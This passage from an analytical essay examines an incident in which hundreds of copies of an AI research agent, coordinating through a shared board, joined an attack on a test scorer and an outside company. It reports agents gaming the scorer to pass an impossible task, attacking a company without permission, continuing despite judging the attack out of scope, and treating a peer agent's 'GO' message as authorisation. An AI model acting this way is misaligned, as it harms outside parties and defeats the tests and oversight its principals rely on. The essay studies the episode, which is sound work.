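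Rao also reports two objections. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, thinks there is no good evidence that the agents felt excitement or frustration. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, blames badly specified objectives and poor security. Rao agrees with much of this but denies that the episode was an ordinary security failure, because the agents divided up work and built on one another's discoveries.

The agents' vocabulary is poor evidence for either side. They called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", but a comment on *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that models may have picked up such labels from news stories about swarms of AI bots.

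### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag the reasons the agents expressed. An agent could have several tags. The table leaves out one technical reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
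| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

This is evidence that a shared goal was the main reason for joining, and that most agents joined without an order. None of the tags mentions admiration for a successful agent, though we might expect some to if prestige had been a major cause. But the researchers had no time to check the tags closely. The tags also cover only what agents wrote, and the BenchForm experiments suggested that a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not match the cause.

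The goal may also have come from the board. If an agent wanted to know more about the scorer because others had told it that the scorer was strict, it shared their goal because they had influenced it. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. The tags are therefore much stronger evidence against prestige than against influence in general.

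Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. Participation had been about 20 per cent before an agent confirmed an important discovery, which suggests that the news mattered a great deal. Copies with the same goal are likely to respond to the same news in the same way, so the high participation is not clear evidence of conformity. Wijk and colleagues also estimated how much each message on the board changed what its readers did, and the most influential was a bundle of code.

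Some agents did respond to their peers' actions or instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued, giving as its reasons that its task was impossible and "peers doing it". Another paused because it had no permission to attack an outside company. A different agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Shared goals and shared news don't easily explain its decision, because the message contained no evidence that the attack was allowed and its sender had no right to allow it.

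The agent probably treated the message as an instruction. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility for requests and assignments on the board generally. If so, prestige isn't needed to explain the effect. It resembles the effect of the order of precedence in Barkett's experiment, except that here another agent wrote the instruction. The influence was limited, since some agents with the same weights read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to join.

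### Inventions that nobody copied

Personal mailboxes show how easily agents responding to the same cause can seem to be copying each other. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without knowing of the first, had the same idea because the main board was overcrowded. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that. Anyone who saw only the finished board would probably assume that the idea had spread from the first agent.

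The board also had more than one inventor. Other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier, but the founder of the main board didn't know about it. When agents began to reply to the founder's request, it wrongly concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same moment, although its own message had probably given most of them the idea. The reflection problem, the difficulty of telling influence from shared causes, can evidently mislead members of a group as well as observers.

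Running the same agents without the board would show how much of their behaviour depended on it. Outside researchers can't do this with the research model, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues never had access to it.

### The four assumptions

The group could keep a record of what an agent had done even if the agent forgot it. The agents' machines sometimes restarted, and an agent could lose part of its recent context. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. The messages were still under its name, so others could go on treating it as the agent that had sent them. The founder's file, like other saved notes, also let its successor continue from where the founder left off.

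Training may also have preserved a habit of organising, though it does not preserve any agent's rank. OpenAI cleared an earlier board at the start of July, and within days new agents built another. They couldn't read the old messages, but their weights came from training in which some agents had used such boards.

This case gives little support to the assumption that exclusion hurts. Wijk and colleagues describe no threat to shut out an agent that refused, although an agent without access to the board would have lost the others' discoveries. The message pressuring KAM1196A appealed to its promise and to the needs of other agents. This resembles the obligation that Deutsch and Gerard's subjects felt when their group could win theatre tickets. It suggests that a copy can respond to an obligation, or imitate a person who does, without any fear of rejection. But the same message also contained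 the false claim that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the obligation from the effect of that claim.

The successor did benefit from its rank, since much of the work it assigned helped its own attempt to pass the test. There is little sign that agents wanted rank for any other reason, and the founder readily handed over its work when a copy with more time asked for its notes. The main coordinators of the attack had no chance of a later reward. All eleven the analysis identified stopped running by early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell, but many ordinary members stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders.

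The agents' judgements were independent only where their experiences differed. When their machines restarted for no obvious reason, one agent suggested that the machines had run out of memory. Others had seen restarts with plenty of memory free, and support for the explanation fell. Another agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and the others quickly dismissed its theory when the prediction was wrong.

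Nobody corrected the belief about the strict scorer in the same way. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so agents still at work had very little evidence of what it did. The founder passed the belief on to its successor, and others got it from the board or from the same paper. That paper did not describe the version of the test OpenAI was running, and the copies could not have learned this from the paper, however many of them read it.
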